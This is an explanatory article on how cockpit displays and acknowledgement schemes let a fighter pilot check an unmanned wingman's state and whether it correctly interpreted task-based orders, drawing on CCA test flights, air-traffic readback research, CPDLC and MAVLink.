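# How cockpit displays show a pilot an unmanned wingman's state and its understanding of orders

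## What the pilot of a fighter needs to know about an unmanned wingman

An unmanned wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and uses its own software to carry out the fighter pilot's orders. This is a form of manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work on one mission with a person in charge. The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps each have a programme for such aircraft, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Only the Air Force's has reached production, with two jets, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril.

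The pilot directs the wingman from another aircraft and may be too far away to see it. Almost everything the pilot knows about the wingman comes over a data link and through the pilot-vehicle interface, the displays and controls the pilot uses to give orders and see the wingman's reports.

### Why the pilot gives tasks

A fighter pilot directing an unmanned wingman also has to fly their own aircraft, while the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, an older kind of military drone, fly it from a ground station and have no other aircraft to look after. In Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*, Jowi Morales lists the work the fighter pilot already has (flying, managing sensor data, judging threats and deciding on weapons) and concludes that manually flying a second aircraft too is nearly impossible. The F-22 has only one seat, so no other crew member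 can take over the job. Remote control also needs an uninterrupted link, which an enemy will try to jam.

The alternative is task-based guidance, in which the pilot orders a result, such as a patrol of an area. Autonomy software aboard the wingman then works out the manoeuvres.

Suppose the order is for a combat air patrol, in which the aircraft flies a repeating pattern to watch and guard an area of sky. The software has to match the message to a task it can perform and fill in the location, altitude, duration and which sensors to turn on. It checks the result against limits such as fuel and closed airspace, plans a route, and steers the aircraft along it. During the flight, it keeps comparing events with what the task requires, and it changes the plan if another aircraft gets in the way or the condition for ending the task is met. Designs divide this work differently, and the companies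 publish little about it.

Giving an unmanned wingman orders is less work for the pilot than flying it directly, but it leaves more room for misunderstanding. While pushing a control stick to the left simply rolls the aircraft left, an order to patrol leaves many details open, and the software may fill one in differently from how the pilot would have.

### Situation awareness, mode, intent and trust

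The pilot needs what human-performance researchers call situation awareness. The standard account, set out by the engineer Mica Endsley in the 1990s, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. The SAT model, a scheme for deciding what a machine should display, is based on the same division. If the pilot is checking the wingman's fuel, the first level is reading the number. The second is knowing that this much fuel allows twenty more minutes over the patrol area. The third is knowing that nobody will be watching the area after that, so a replacement has to set off before then. A fuel gauge provides only the first level, and the pilot has to work out the rest by mental arithmetic, which leaves little time for it in a fight.

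Predicting what the wingman will do depends heavily on knowing its mode, the set of rules that determines how it responds to events and orders. When its radar picks up an unknown aircraft, for example, the wingman reports the contact and keeps patrolling under one set of rules, but turns to follow it under another. If it has switched to its rules for a lost link, it may ignore the contact and fly home. The wingman looks the same on a map in all these cases until it acts, so a pilot who knows its position but has the mode wrong can badly misjudge what it will do.

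Intent is the narrower matter of what the wingman is set to do next. When a wingman banks south-west at the southern end of its patrol pattern, it may be starting another lap or leaving for base, and the two look alike for the first several seconds. A display that shows the wingman's next leg, and not just its position, lets the pilot tell them apart.

The pilot also has to decide how closely to monitor the wingman. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how dependable the machine is in the situation at hand. The same wingman might hold a patrol pattern faultlessly but be poor at telling an airliner from a bomber. A pilot who trusts it equally with both tasks will accept bad reports if that trust is high, or, if it is low, will check every lap of the pattern and save no work by using the wingman.

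### A healthy aircraft on the wrong task

All of these terms concern two questions that the pilot has to keep asking: what state is the wingman in, and did it understand the order? State means the wingman's current position, fuel, sensor and link status, faults and task. The word "understand" applies loosely to software, and here it means only that the wingman is running the task the pilot intended.

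Suppose a pilot tells the wingman, "Patrol the northern area until fuel reaches the return limit, and report any aircraft you find." "Northern area" could mean a patrol box that planners drew on the map before take-off, or the airspace north of the pilot's current position. Early in the mission the two may coincide, so it does not matter which meaning the software uses. But if the pilot has since chased a contact well off the planned route, the airspace to the pilot's north is no longer the planned box.

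An unmanned wingman can be in good working order and still fly to the wrong place. If the pilot means the airspace to the north but the wingman goes to a different area, the display may correctly show a healthy engine, a working radar, a strong link, plenty of fuel and a tidy flight pattern. None of these readings alerts the pilot to the mistake. At 480 knots the wingman covers eight nautical miles a minute, so if the pilot takes five minutes to notice, it may be forty nautical miles from where it should be, with the same distance to fly back.

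Now suppose the software picks the right airspace, but the wingman's radar has lost most of its range. The wingman has understood the order but can't carry it out properly. It flies to the airspace and starts its pattern, so its flight path matches the order, but it reports no aircraft because it can detect hardly any. The pilot, who asked for a report of anything found, takes the silence to mean the airspace is empty.

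Checking a wingman's state and checking its understanding of orders require different kinds of evidence. The wingman can establish much of its own state, because sensors can measure fuel and temperature and a self-test can catch a weak radar. But no sensor aboard can detect a misread order, because the error is a difference between the task the wingman is doing and the one the pilot meant. Only the pilot knows what was meant, so the interface has to show how the wingman interpreted the order and let the pilot compare the two.

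A pilot who confuses a fault in the wingman with a misunderstood order is likely to choose the wrong remedy. A wingman that heads home early may have a fuel leak, or it may have calculated its return limit for a more distant base than the pilot assumed. The pilot can replace a leaking wingman, but a misreading requires a corrected order, because a replacement with the same software would repeat the mistake.

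An order can also be ambiguous when the pilot taps a screen instead of speaking. A menu entry labelled "North" can be read two ways, just as the spoken words can. Drawing the area on a map with a finger removes that ambiguity but takes more of the pilot's attention.

### The flights of 2025 and 2026

Until late 2026 the Air Force and the manufacturers mostly tested these ideas with a stand-in, the MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics has used in this role for more than five years. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot commanded one in flight over the Nevada Test and Training Range. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025), the pilot's orders went through a tablet and a computing module called GRACE in the F-22, and the companies paid for the flight themselves. Lockheed Martin (2025) says the pilot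 ordered the drone to carry out "a specific mission profile" but doesn't describe it.

The next F-22 flight that the makers describe in any detail took place on 13 February 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) reports that the pilot ordered tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, a combat air patrol and the engagement of an airborne threat. Of the orders on public record, the patrol is the closest to the first half of the northern-area order.

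In the spring of 2026, an F-35 pilot at Edwards commanded an airborne MQ-20 through a satellite link while the F-35 was on the ground. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) describes the same sort of orders as in February, along with one that resembles "report any aircraft you find", in which the MQ-20 passed ADS-B tracks to the fighter. ADS-B is the signal by which aircraft broadcast their own position, so this was easier than finding aircraft that hide. The flight lasted three and a half hours, according to Autonodyne (2026), the Boston company that made the interface. It was a reasonable test of the link, but it did not test workload because the pilot had no aircraft to fly.

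In July, Anduril's YFQ-44A, a prototype of one of the production designs, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a virtual target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that testers had first confirmed in simulation that the aircraft executed its operator's commands precisely. This check is necessary, but a wingman would also pass it by flying to the wrong patrol box if the command it received named that box. Crewed fighters also flew beside both prototypes that summer but did not control them, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*.

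That changed in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in the air. Stassis (2026), citing the Air Force's announcement in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot gave high-level directives and that software aboard the YFQ-44A interpreted and executed them in real time, with manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The flight used task-based guidance with one of the designs that squadrons are to receive. Outsiders cannot judge how hard the test was because, as Airforce Technology points out, the Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor the combat tasks and gave no details of the autonomy software. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, in *ABD, yeni nesil havacılık paradigmasını test etti*, also complains that the Air Force did not disclose the cockpit layout or how the pilot entered the orders.

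### What Bashi is, and where it sat

The interface in several of these flights is called Bashi, and press accounts of it are muddled. Air Force Times placed it aboard the MQ-20 in the February flight. Trimble's *Bashi Tablet Unveiled As Interface Between F-22s, CCAs* called it a tablet. General Atomics wrote only that the F-22 sent commands "via" Bashi in its February announcement, which may have caused the confusion.

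Autonodyne, which makes the Bashi command-and-control software, leaves little doubt that the pilot uses it on a tablet in the fighter. Its announcement of the February flight says the F-22 pilot directed the MQ-20 "using the Bashi tablet" (Autonodyne, 2026). Its later release on the F-35 test puts the tablet in the fighter's cockpit, as does General Atomics. Air Force Times reported the wrong aircraft. None of the companies' releases says whether the tablet is on the pilot's thigh or fixed to a panel.

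Lockheed Martin told the defence news site TWZ that the Nevada flight of October 2025 used an interface from its own Skunk Works division (*F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*). Autonodyne also claims flights from the last quarter of 2025, but it places them at Edwards and in Tucson, so the two claims do not conflict. The YFQ-44A flight of October 2026 may have used Bashi. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because Autonodyne holds a sole-source Air Force contract to develop and integrate a pilot-vehicle interface and had named the YFQ-44A among the aircraft to come next.

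Less is publicly known about what the pilots saw in return. Autonodyne says that in the late-2025 flights the tablet transmitted and displayed all the autonomy commands. Such a display can help a pilot notice an order entered by mistake, but not an order the wingman has misread. General Atomics mentions that the MQ-20 exchanged messages with the F-22 in February and "critical autonomous responses" with the F-35 in the spring. The companies' releases do not describe those responses, which could have been anything from a bare receipt to a full account of the task. The releases also give no figures for how quickly or accurately a pilot could tell what the wingman was doing. The flights show that a fighter pilot can send an order to an uncrewed jet and that the jet will act on it, but they provide no public evidence on whether the pilot could have caught a misread order.

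### Production orders and the number of wingmen per pilot

On 17 June 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced contracts to develop and produce its first CCAs. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, 2026). Later announcements add a goal of 500 by 2032.

The Air Force is buying the autonomy software separately from the airframes. Six companies may compete to supply it, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have funding to speed up their versions. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by the summer of 2027. A common government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, is meant to let any of the six programs run on either aircraft. Two wingmen that look identical might therefore carry different software, or the same one might carry a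 new version after an update. A shared message format does not guarantee that both programs or versions will interpret "northern area" the same way, so the trust a pilot has built up with one may not be justified with the next.

The Air Force's acquisition leaders regard the interface as unfinished. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports remarks by Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the service's top acquisition office, on 1 December 2026 at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation. Cropsey said the mental load on military operators in general was already overwhelming them in real time. He warned that in the CCA work "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He wants a pilot's choices to be largely intuitive, and the trial and error to happen in simulation before anyone's life depends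 on it.

His model is the mobile phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. The comparison works well for giving orders but less well for checking them. A phone stays simple by hiding its workings, which does little harm when a wrong tap only opens the wrong app. A pilot whose wingman has gone to the wrong box needs to see some of the aircraft's workings. Cropsey's warning rules out showing all of them, so the designer has to choose which to show, and the choice gets harder with every aircraft added.

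It is not settled how many unmanned wingmen each pilot will have. Trevithick cites past proposals ranging from three to eight per crewed fighter, and finds the Air Force's current expectation unclear. A pilot with eight would have to keep track of each one's state and its understanding of orders while flying the fighter. In *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance*, Lockheed Martin claims to have demonstrated a touchscreen tablet that lets one F-22 or F-35 pilot direct several drones. In the F-22 and F-35 tests of 2025 and 2026 that the Air Force and the makers have described, each pilot had one drone.

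## How an order is acknowledged, and what each acknowledgement proves

An acknowledgement is a reply that reports whether a wingman has received, accepted or refused an order. A wingman may receive an order that it cannot carry out, or accept one that it will not start for another ten minutes. In both cases, a pilot who takes the reply to mean that the wingman is carrying out the order will be wrong.

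### From the tablet to the wingman and back

Suppose the pilot enters the northern-area order on a tablet: patrol the area until fuel reaches the return limit, and report any aircraft. Software in the fighter encodes the order as a digital message, and a radio transmits it. The wingman's radio receives the message and passes it to the autonomy software, which decodes it, checks whether the task is feasible, accepts the task and starts flying it. Any reply follows the same path in reverse. The Nevada flight of October 2025 used such a chain. Mobility Engineering Tech's *F-22 Pilot Controls Drone With Tablet* describes one L3Harris radio in the F-22 and another in the MQ-20, but doesn't mention replies.

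Each step can fail after the earlier ones have succeeded, so a reply can make six different claims.

| What the reply claims | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrived | The link carried that message | Whether the software can decode it |
| It could be read | The format is valid and nothing is garbled | Whether the wingman can do the task |
| The task is possible | The task passed the software's checks | Whether the wingman will do it, and whether conditions will change |
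| The order is accepted | The software has taken on a task | When it will start, and what it takes the order to mean |
| The task has begun | The wingman is carrying out a task under this order | Whether it is the task the pilot meant |
| The task is finished | The software's own test for the end of the task is met | Whether the pilot got the result they wanted |

A reply that the task is possible can go out of date quickly. The wingman may have enough fuel when it checks but too little ten minutes later because it had to fly around another aircraft. The reply also covers only what the software checks. If the software doesn't compare the radar's current range with the range the patrol needs, a wingman with a weak radar will still report that the task is possible.

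The "finished" reply is limited in a similar way. The patrol ends when fuel reaches the return limit, so the pilot can tell from the reply that the wingman is leaving, but not whether it watched the right area. The wingman can send all six replies, all of them true, even if it has picked the wrong northern area.

### What conversation has to do with it

Research on conversation helps explain why a reply can be true and still mislead. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that uttering a sentence is only half of communicating it. In a recorded exchange they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Although Alan had already spoken the question, he had not managed to ask it until Barbara cleared up what he had said.

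They call the process grounding. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The listener may have missed the utterance, noticed it without hearing it correctly, heard it correctly without understanding it, or understood it. The two people stop when both believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. An order to release a weapon would need stronger evidence of understanding than an order to fly another lap.

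According to Clark and Brennan, speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood and don't assume that silence means success. A nod or an "uh huh" provides some evidence, but a relevant next turn in the conversation usually provides more, because it shows what the listener took the words to mean. In a Marx Brothers joke that they quote, Groucho says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico answers "Awright, where should I meet him?" The "Awright" alone would have passed for an acknowledgement, but the question shows that Chico misunderstood. Similarly, a pilot may learn more from the direction in which a wingman turns than from its "accepted" message.

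Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, applied the idea to machines that take commands. In one of her examples, a man tries to copy a report and then a budget into a directory called "public", and the computer returns its usual prompt after each command. He had forgotten to create the directory, so the computer copied the report to a file named "public" and then overwrote it with the budget. Both commands were legal, so the computer had no error to report. Brennan concludes that software which reports only its failures leaves users unable to spot mistakes it cannot recognise. Misreading "northern area" is a mistake of this kind.

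Brennan and Eric Hulteen divided a machine's progress through a command into eight states: not attending, attending, receiving, recognising, interpreting, intending, acting and reporting. Receiving and recognising correspond to the message arriving and being readable, and the last three correspond roughly to accepted, begun and finished. None of the six replies corresponds to interpreting, the step where the software determines what the words mean before it commits to a command. A wingman that replies "accepted" has already chosen a northern area, but the reply does not show which one. For risky commands, Brennan would have the machine state its interpretation and ask before acting.

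Brennan advises against sending a message at every state because that would be tedious. Reaching one state normally implies success at the earlier ones, so a single "accepted" can also mean that the order arrived, was decoded and is feasible. This shortcut is safe only if the software makes those checks before sending "accepted". Brennan's examples come mostly from college students' problems with ordinary computer programs, and her chapter doesn't measure how many errors her scheme would prevent.

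### Readback and how often it fails

Pilots and air traffic controllers use a stronger form of spoken acknowledgement. When a controller gives an altitude or a heading, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as quoted in AVweb's *Say Again? #4*, calls this "mutual verification". A mistake in the repetition is a readback error, and a controller's failure to correct it is a hearback error.

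A readback can reveal a mistake that a controller would miss if the pilot only said "roger". *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) gives an example in which a controller orders a descent to four thousand feet and the pilot reads back five thousand. If the pilot had answered "roger", the controller would not have noticed the mistake until the aircraft levelled off at the wrong height, perhaps in the path of another.

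*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of radio traffic from the centre that controls high-level flights around Kansas City. Controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions. Pilots read back nine of them wrongly (eight radio frequencies and one altitude), and controllers failed to correct two of these errors. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) compiles error rates from earlier studies of airport towers and of the busy airspace around airports.

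| Recordings | Readback errors | Errors that controllers did not correct |
|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 study | 0.76% | 11% |
| En route, Kansas City, 2016 | 0.77% | 22% |
| Airport towers, 1990s | 1% or less | 40% |
| Airspace around airports, later study | 6% | 92% |

The right-hand column is much less certain than the middle one. With two misses out of nine, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%, so the first three rows may not differ at all. The last row comes from a study that counted differently, which may explain much of the gap. About one instruction in 600 ended in an uncorrected error in the Kansas City recordings, while the figures for the airspace around airports imply about one in 18.

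Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, scored 51 hours of en route recordings item by item and found fault with about 71% of pilots' replies. Most of these replies only left something out, and about 4% of all replies contained a wrong or transposed item, so the fault rate depends heavily on whether omissions are counted. Many omissions are harmless. Chen and colleagues describe a pilot at Kennedy airport in New York who left out the word "right" when repeating a taxi instruction, and the controller let it pass, probably because the airport map made the turn obvious. But a pilot in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* repeats "turn left" without the heading, and the controller cannot tell whether the pilot knows where to stop turning.

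Wrong and transposed items became more common when a message covered two or more topics, such as an altitude and a speed. The northern-area order covers where to patrol, when to stop and what to report. A computer will retain all three parts, but a pilot checking its readback might forget the third.

For unmanned wingmen, the hearback rates are more relevant than the error rates, which don't carry over because a digital link does not mishear numbers as people do. If a wingman reads its orders back, the fighter pilot has to listen for mistakes, as a controller does, while also flying. Controllers miss some mistakes even though they are trained to catch them and have no aircraft to fly.

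Software can do part of the checking. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) reports on a system that caught 81% of readback errors in real recordings from Icelandic-controlled airspace. That figure doesn't count false alarms, which matter a lot because about 99 readbacks in 100 are correct. Two cases in *SCOPE* (2026) show how hard it is to avoid both missed errors and false alarms. One component of the *SCOPE* system accepted "30" as a readback of heading 330 and rejected another readback that only changed the wording. A language model judged both correctly.

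An accurate readback proves only that the words got through. When a wingman repeats "northern area", the pilot learns very little, because error-detecting codes in the message can already establish that it arrived intact.

### WILCO, UNABLE and STANDBY

Controllers can also send orders to airline pilots as text, through controller-pilot datalink communications (CPDLC). The pilot answers most instructions with a short standard reply instead of a readback. The FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* gives each reply a fixed meaning. ROGER means the message has arrived. WILCO means the pilot understands the instruction and will comply, UNABLE means the pilot cannot comply, and STANDBY means an answer will follow shortly. ROGER is not a valid reply to an instruction to climb, so a pilot cannot answer such an order by confirming only that it arrived.

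Under the same rules, WILCO and UNABLE close the message, while STANDBY leaves it open. Some equipment can also send a logical acknowledgement, an automatic receipt that involves no decision by the pilot. The pilot reports starting or finishing an action with separate messages, such as DESCENDING TO with an altitude, or BACK ON ROUTE. A controller who wants more than WILCO can send CONFIRM ASSIGNED ALTITUDE, and the pilot replies with the altitude.

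Text messages prevent mishearing, but Lennertz and colleagues point out that a controller can still send the wrong clearance and a pilot can misread the right one. A WILCO reply doesn't reveal either mistake. A pilot who sends WILCO vouches that they understood the instruction, whereas the same reply from a wingman would mean only that its software had matched the message to a task.

### The two meanings of "accepted"

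MAVLink is an open message protocol for drones, with a published set of replies to commands. According to MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, "accepted" means that the command is valid and the drone will attempt it, not that the drone has completed it. Most commands get only that one reply. For a long-running command, the drone sends "in progress", with a percentage if it can supply one, and then closes the exchange with "accepted", "failed" or "cancelled". Here "accepted" means that the task ended successfully, so a display must account for the kind of command to label the reply correctly.

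Software that adopts the protocol can blur this distinction further. *VehicleCommandAck (UORB message)*, part of the documentation for the PX4 drone autopilot, states that it follows MAVLink's definition but describes the code as "Command ACCEPTED and EXECUTED". A programmer who relied on that description could build a display that showed "done" when the drone had only accepted the order. The CCA programme faces the same risk if its software suppliers interpret a shared code differently.

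MAVLink handles ambiguous coordinates well. A command that contains a position can state its coordinate frame, the reference from which the drone should measure the numbers. A drone that cannot use that frame must refuse the command with a specific code, and the protocol treats using another frame as an error. This lets the sender learn of the problem before the drone flies to the wrong place. It would help with coordinates measured from the wrong origin, but not with a name such as "northern area" that has two meanings.

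| Claim | Voice | CPDLC | MAVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | "Roger" | Logical acknowledgement or ROGER | Any acknowledgement |
| Could be read | Readback | ERROR if not | "Unsupported" if the command is unknown |
| Possible | "Unable" if not | UNABLE if not | "Denied" or "temporarily rejected" if not |
| Accepted | "Wilco" | WILCO | "Accepted" |
| Begun | A spoken report | A report such as DESCENDING TO | "In progress" |
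| Finished | A spoken report | A report such as BACK ON ROUTE | "Accepted" for long-running commands |

There appears to be no comparable public list of the replies that an unmanned wingman sends a fighter pilot, or of those that the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture requires. The makers' descriptions are too vague to substitute for one. For example, AviationPros' *GA-ASI and USAF Conduct Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstration*, a company announcement of the test with an F-35 on the ground, states that the MQ-20's autonomy software "accepted the commands". It is not public whether this meant that the software had received the commands or that it had committed to carrying them out.

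### Why silence is ambiguous

If no reply comes back, the order may not have reached the wingman, the reply may not have reached the fighter, or the software may still be working on an answer. The pilot's screen looks the same in each case, but the wingman is still on its old task if the order was lost and on its way to the patrol area if only the reply was lost. Brennan describes people reacting to this kind of silence from a computer by repeating the command, rephrasing it or clicking again and again, which can queue up inputs they never intended.

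A pilot who gets no reply can't tell whether the wingman received the order. Suppose each message, in either direction, has an independent 10% chance of being lost. The order then fails to arrive 10% of the time, and it arrives but the reply is lost 9% of the time. After one unanswered order, the chance that the wingman has it is 9 in 19, or about 47%. If the fighter sends the order three times and hears nothing, the chance rises to about 85%, because it is less likely that all three transmissions were lost than that at least one arrived and its reply was lost.

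Jamming would invalidate this calculation, because the failures would no longer be independent. If the enemy blocks the outward link for a minute, all three copies fail. The fighter's software can't distinguish jamming from chance failures just by counting missing replies.

Adding more replies doesn't fully remove the doubt. Computer scientists explain why with the two generals problem. Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy army and can win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn, but will not attack without a reply. The second general replies, but doesn't know whether the reply got through, and so wants a confirmation. The first general then has the same doubt about whether the confirmation got through.

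If some fixed exchange of messages could guarantee a joint attack, there would be a shortest one that works. The enemy may capture its last messenger, so the plan would have to work even if that message never arrived. But then the generals could leave the message out and have a shorter exchange that works, which is a contradiction. No finite exchange can therefore give both generals certainty. Kruijff-Korbayová (2005), in *Grounding in Conversation*, concludes that people in ordinary conversation act on their own beliefs about what they share. Her lecture notes call this the Byzantine generals problem, but that name belongs to a different puzzle, about traitors among the generals.

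Clark and Brennan describe a similar regress in conversation, where every "uh huh" is itself an utterance that the other person has to hear. People avoid it because they take a relevant next turn or continued attention as evidence of understanding, with no separate acknowledgement needed, and because they settle for enough evidence rather than certainty.

For the patrol order, the pilot needs much less assurance than the two generals do. A single reply received from the wingman proves that it has the order, and it hardly matters whether the wingman gets confirmation that the pilot has seen the reply. The problem is serious when the two aircraft must act together. If the fighter will enter defended airspace only with the wingman in position to cover it, and the wingman will leave its post only once it has confirmation that the fighter is coming, no number of messages can give both aircraft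 the confirmation they need. A planner can avoid this by giving the wingman a task it can safely start alone and letting the pilot commit after seeing the wingman in position.

### Order numbers, timeouts and safe repetition

Designers can't remove the doubt, so they try to make it harmless. They usually have the system resend the order if no reply arrives within a set time, called the timeout. In MAVLink, the ground station resends the order a limited number of times before giving up. An older copy of the MAVLink guide, *Command Protocol*, shows a counter in the message rising from 0 to 1 on the second attempt.

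A timeout should be long enough to avoid needless repeats but short enough not to leave the pilot waiting. In the Kansas City recordings, an average of eight seconds passed between the start of a controller's frequency change and the start of the pilot's answer, but the longest gap was eight minutes and twenty seconds. Controllers had to repeat 5.5% of the transmissions that carried clearances or instructions because they got no immediate response. Software should answer faster and more consistently than people, so a wingman's timeout can be shorter, but it still has to allow for the slowest normal trip over the link, which may run through satellites.

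Repeating an order is safe only if carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Engineers call such orders idempotent. "Patrol this box until 14:30" is idempotent, but "Turn left thirty degrees" is not, because a wingman that carries out both copies turns sixty degrees. Designers can often rewrite an order to make it idempotent, in this case by giving the heading to turn to.

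Giving each order its own number protects against the remaining cases. If order 17 arrives twice, the wingman recognises the number, skips the duplicate and repeats its earlier reply. The number also ties a reply to the right order. *Question about handling command ACK ambiguity*, a discussion among drone developers, describes a ground station that commands one flight mode and then another. If a reply identifies only the type of command, the ground station can't match it to one of the two commands. The advice there is to send one such command at a time and wait for the reply. For airliner datalink, the *Global Operational Data Link Document (GOLD)* (2010), from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, lists an identification number for each message and a reference number that links a reply to the message it answers.

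Numbering orders also helps when an old one arrives late. Suppose the pilot sends order 17, to patrol the northern area, gets no reply, and then sends order 18, to come back. A delayed copy of 17 could reach the wingman after 18 and send it north. If the wingman ignores any order older than the latest one it has accepted, it would disregard 17 and continue its return. If 18 never arrives, an expiry time on each order can still stop the wingman from acting on 17 when it arrives very late.

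The wording of a reply can still mislead the sender. Under MAVLink's rules, a drone that is busy with a long-running command answers a second copy of it with "temporarily rejected". If the first "in progress" reply was lost, the sender may receive a rejection while the drone is carrying out the order. MAVLink also has the ground station close the exchange on its own side if it times out waiting for a progress report, but the drone may still be flying the task.

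### Marking "sent", "accepted" and "no reply"

The pilot's screen should distinguish what the fighter has sent from what the wingman has confirmed. The screen can show "sent" as soon as the radio transmits the patrol order, but it should not yet draw the wingman on its new route, because the wingman may never have received the order. A dashed outline for the requested area and a solid one for the last confirmed task would let the pilot see the difference without reading text.

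The display should show "accepted" only when a reply arrives with the number of that order. "Accepted" should also look different from "begun", since the wingman may finish another task before it starts the new one. A time beside the word is useful because a fighter pilot who looks back at the tablet after a minute of hard manoeuvring needs to tell a fresh acceptance from an old one. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* describes a similar feature, a datalink page that shows the crew's own reply, such as WILCO or UNABLE, with the time they sent it.

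If the wingman has not answered after the timeout and all automatic repeats, the display should show "no reply". "Failed" or "rejected" would imply that the wingman is still on its old task, but nobody in the fighter knows whether it is. The display should keep showing both the old task and the unanswered one so that the pilot can compare them with any position reports that still arrive.

The alert should not sound at the first missed reply. Chen and colleagues asked ten retired controllers about a display for readback errors. The controllers liked the idea of delaying the alert in case the controller corrected the error unprompted. A wingman's display could likewise wait while the automatic repeats run. The controllers rejected a feature that would suggest what to say next, because it took too much of the decision away from them. These were opinions about a design, not results from a working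 system, and tower controllers have less to do with their hands than a fighter pilot.

When the FAA's system marks certain datalink replies as overdue, the controller asks by radio. A pilot may have no second channel to a wingman, so replacing an unanswered order needs more care. Under FAA procedures, controllers override an open datalink clearance by voice, and if the clearance had several parts, they must restate all of it. They may cancel the old message only after the pilot has acknowledged the new one. The equivalent for a wingman is a complete new order with a higher number. The old order stays on the screen as unresolved until the wingman accepts its replacement.

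## How the wingman shows what it took the order to mean

An "accepted" reply to the northern-area order refers to the task the software derived from it. The pilot still can't tell whether the wingman will patrol the box that planners drew before take-off or the airspace north of the fighter. To find out, the pilot needs a restatement, which gives the wingman's interpretation of the order in words or on a map. Unlike a readback, a restatement changes with the area the software has chosen. This works only if the interface builds the restatement from the task the wingman is about to fly. If the tablet in the fighter draws the patrol area from its own copy of the order, the pilot sees the tablet's interpretation, which may differ from the wingman's.

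### The northern area in miles and minutes

Suppose the planned box lies twenty nautical miles north of a turning point on the planned route. The pilot is now forty miles east of that turning point, with the wingman alongside, and wants the wingman to watch the airspace twenty miles to the north. At 480 knots, the wingman can fly due north and arrive in two and a half minutes. If the software has picked the planned box instead, the wingman turns west-north-west and flies about forty-five miles, which takes a little over five and a half minutes.

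The table shows what the pilot would see or hear in each case. The times are rough estimates, assuming speech at 150 words a minute and a map with north at the top.

| Means of checking | If the software chose the planned box | If it chose the airspace to the north | Pilot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo of the order | "Patrolling northern area" | "Patrolling northern area" | 1 second |
| Restatement in words | "Patrolling planned box, forty-five miles west-north-west of you" | "Patrolling twenty miles north of you" | 2 to 5 seconds |
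| Map preview | A route and a box up and to the left of the fighter | A route and a box straight above it | 1 to 2 seconds |
| List of intended steps | "Arrive in 5 min 35 s", then the rest of the task | "Arrive in 2 min 30 s", then the rest of the task | 5 seconds or more |
| Question to the pilot | "Planned box, or north of you?" | The same question | About 4 seconds, with the answer |

The echo would not expose the error, but the other four would, whichever area the pilot had in mind, as long as the pilot pays attention to them.

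The map preview is the quickest, but it depends on the map's scale. If the pilot has zoomed in on a nearby contact, the planned box is off the screen and the preview shows only a line leaving the display. The line goes the wrong way, but a busy pilot may not notice. A spoken bearing and distance work at any map scale, and the pilot can listen while looking outside.

A map also leaves out much of the order, such as when the wingman will leave and what it will report. A list of intended steps can cover both: fly to the area, switch on the radar, report each new contact, leave for a named base at 14:50. A pilot who expected the wingman to stay until 15:10 can then ask why it plans to leave earlier.

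### What a task form rules out

A form can prevent some misreadings by making the pilot resolve ambiguities while entering the order. Dudek and Schulte's *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* divides a task into an action, a target, success criteria and constraints. For the example order, the action is to patrol, the target is an area, and the task succeeds if the wingman stays until its fuel reaches the return limit. The constraints might include a height or a choice of sensor. In their version of task-based guidance, the pilot must specify at least the action and the target, and then the pilot or the software assigns the task to a particular aircraft at a particular time.

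In this scheme the target has to be a point, a moving point, a line or an area, so the pilot can't just enter "north". The form would accept a stored box labelled "North", but the pilot could still misread the label. Filling in a form can also make the pilot notice a question they had not considered, such as whether an area "north of me" should stay where it is or move with the fighter.

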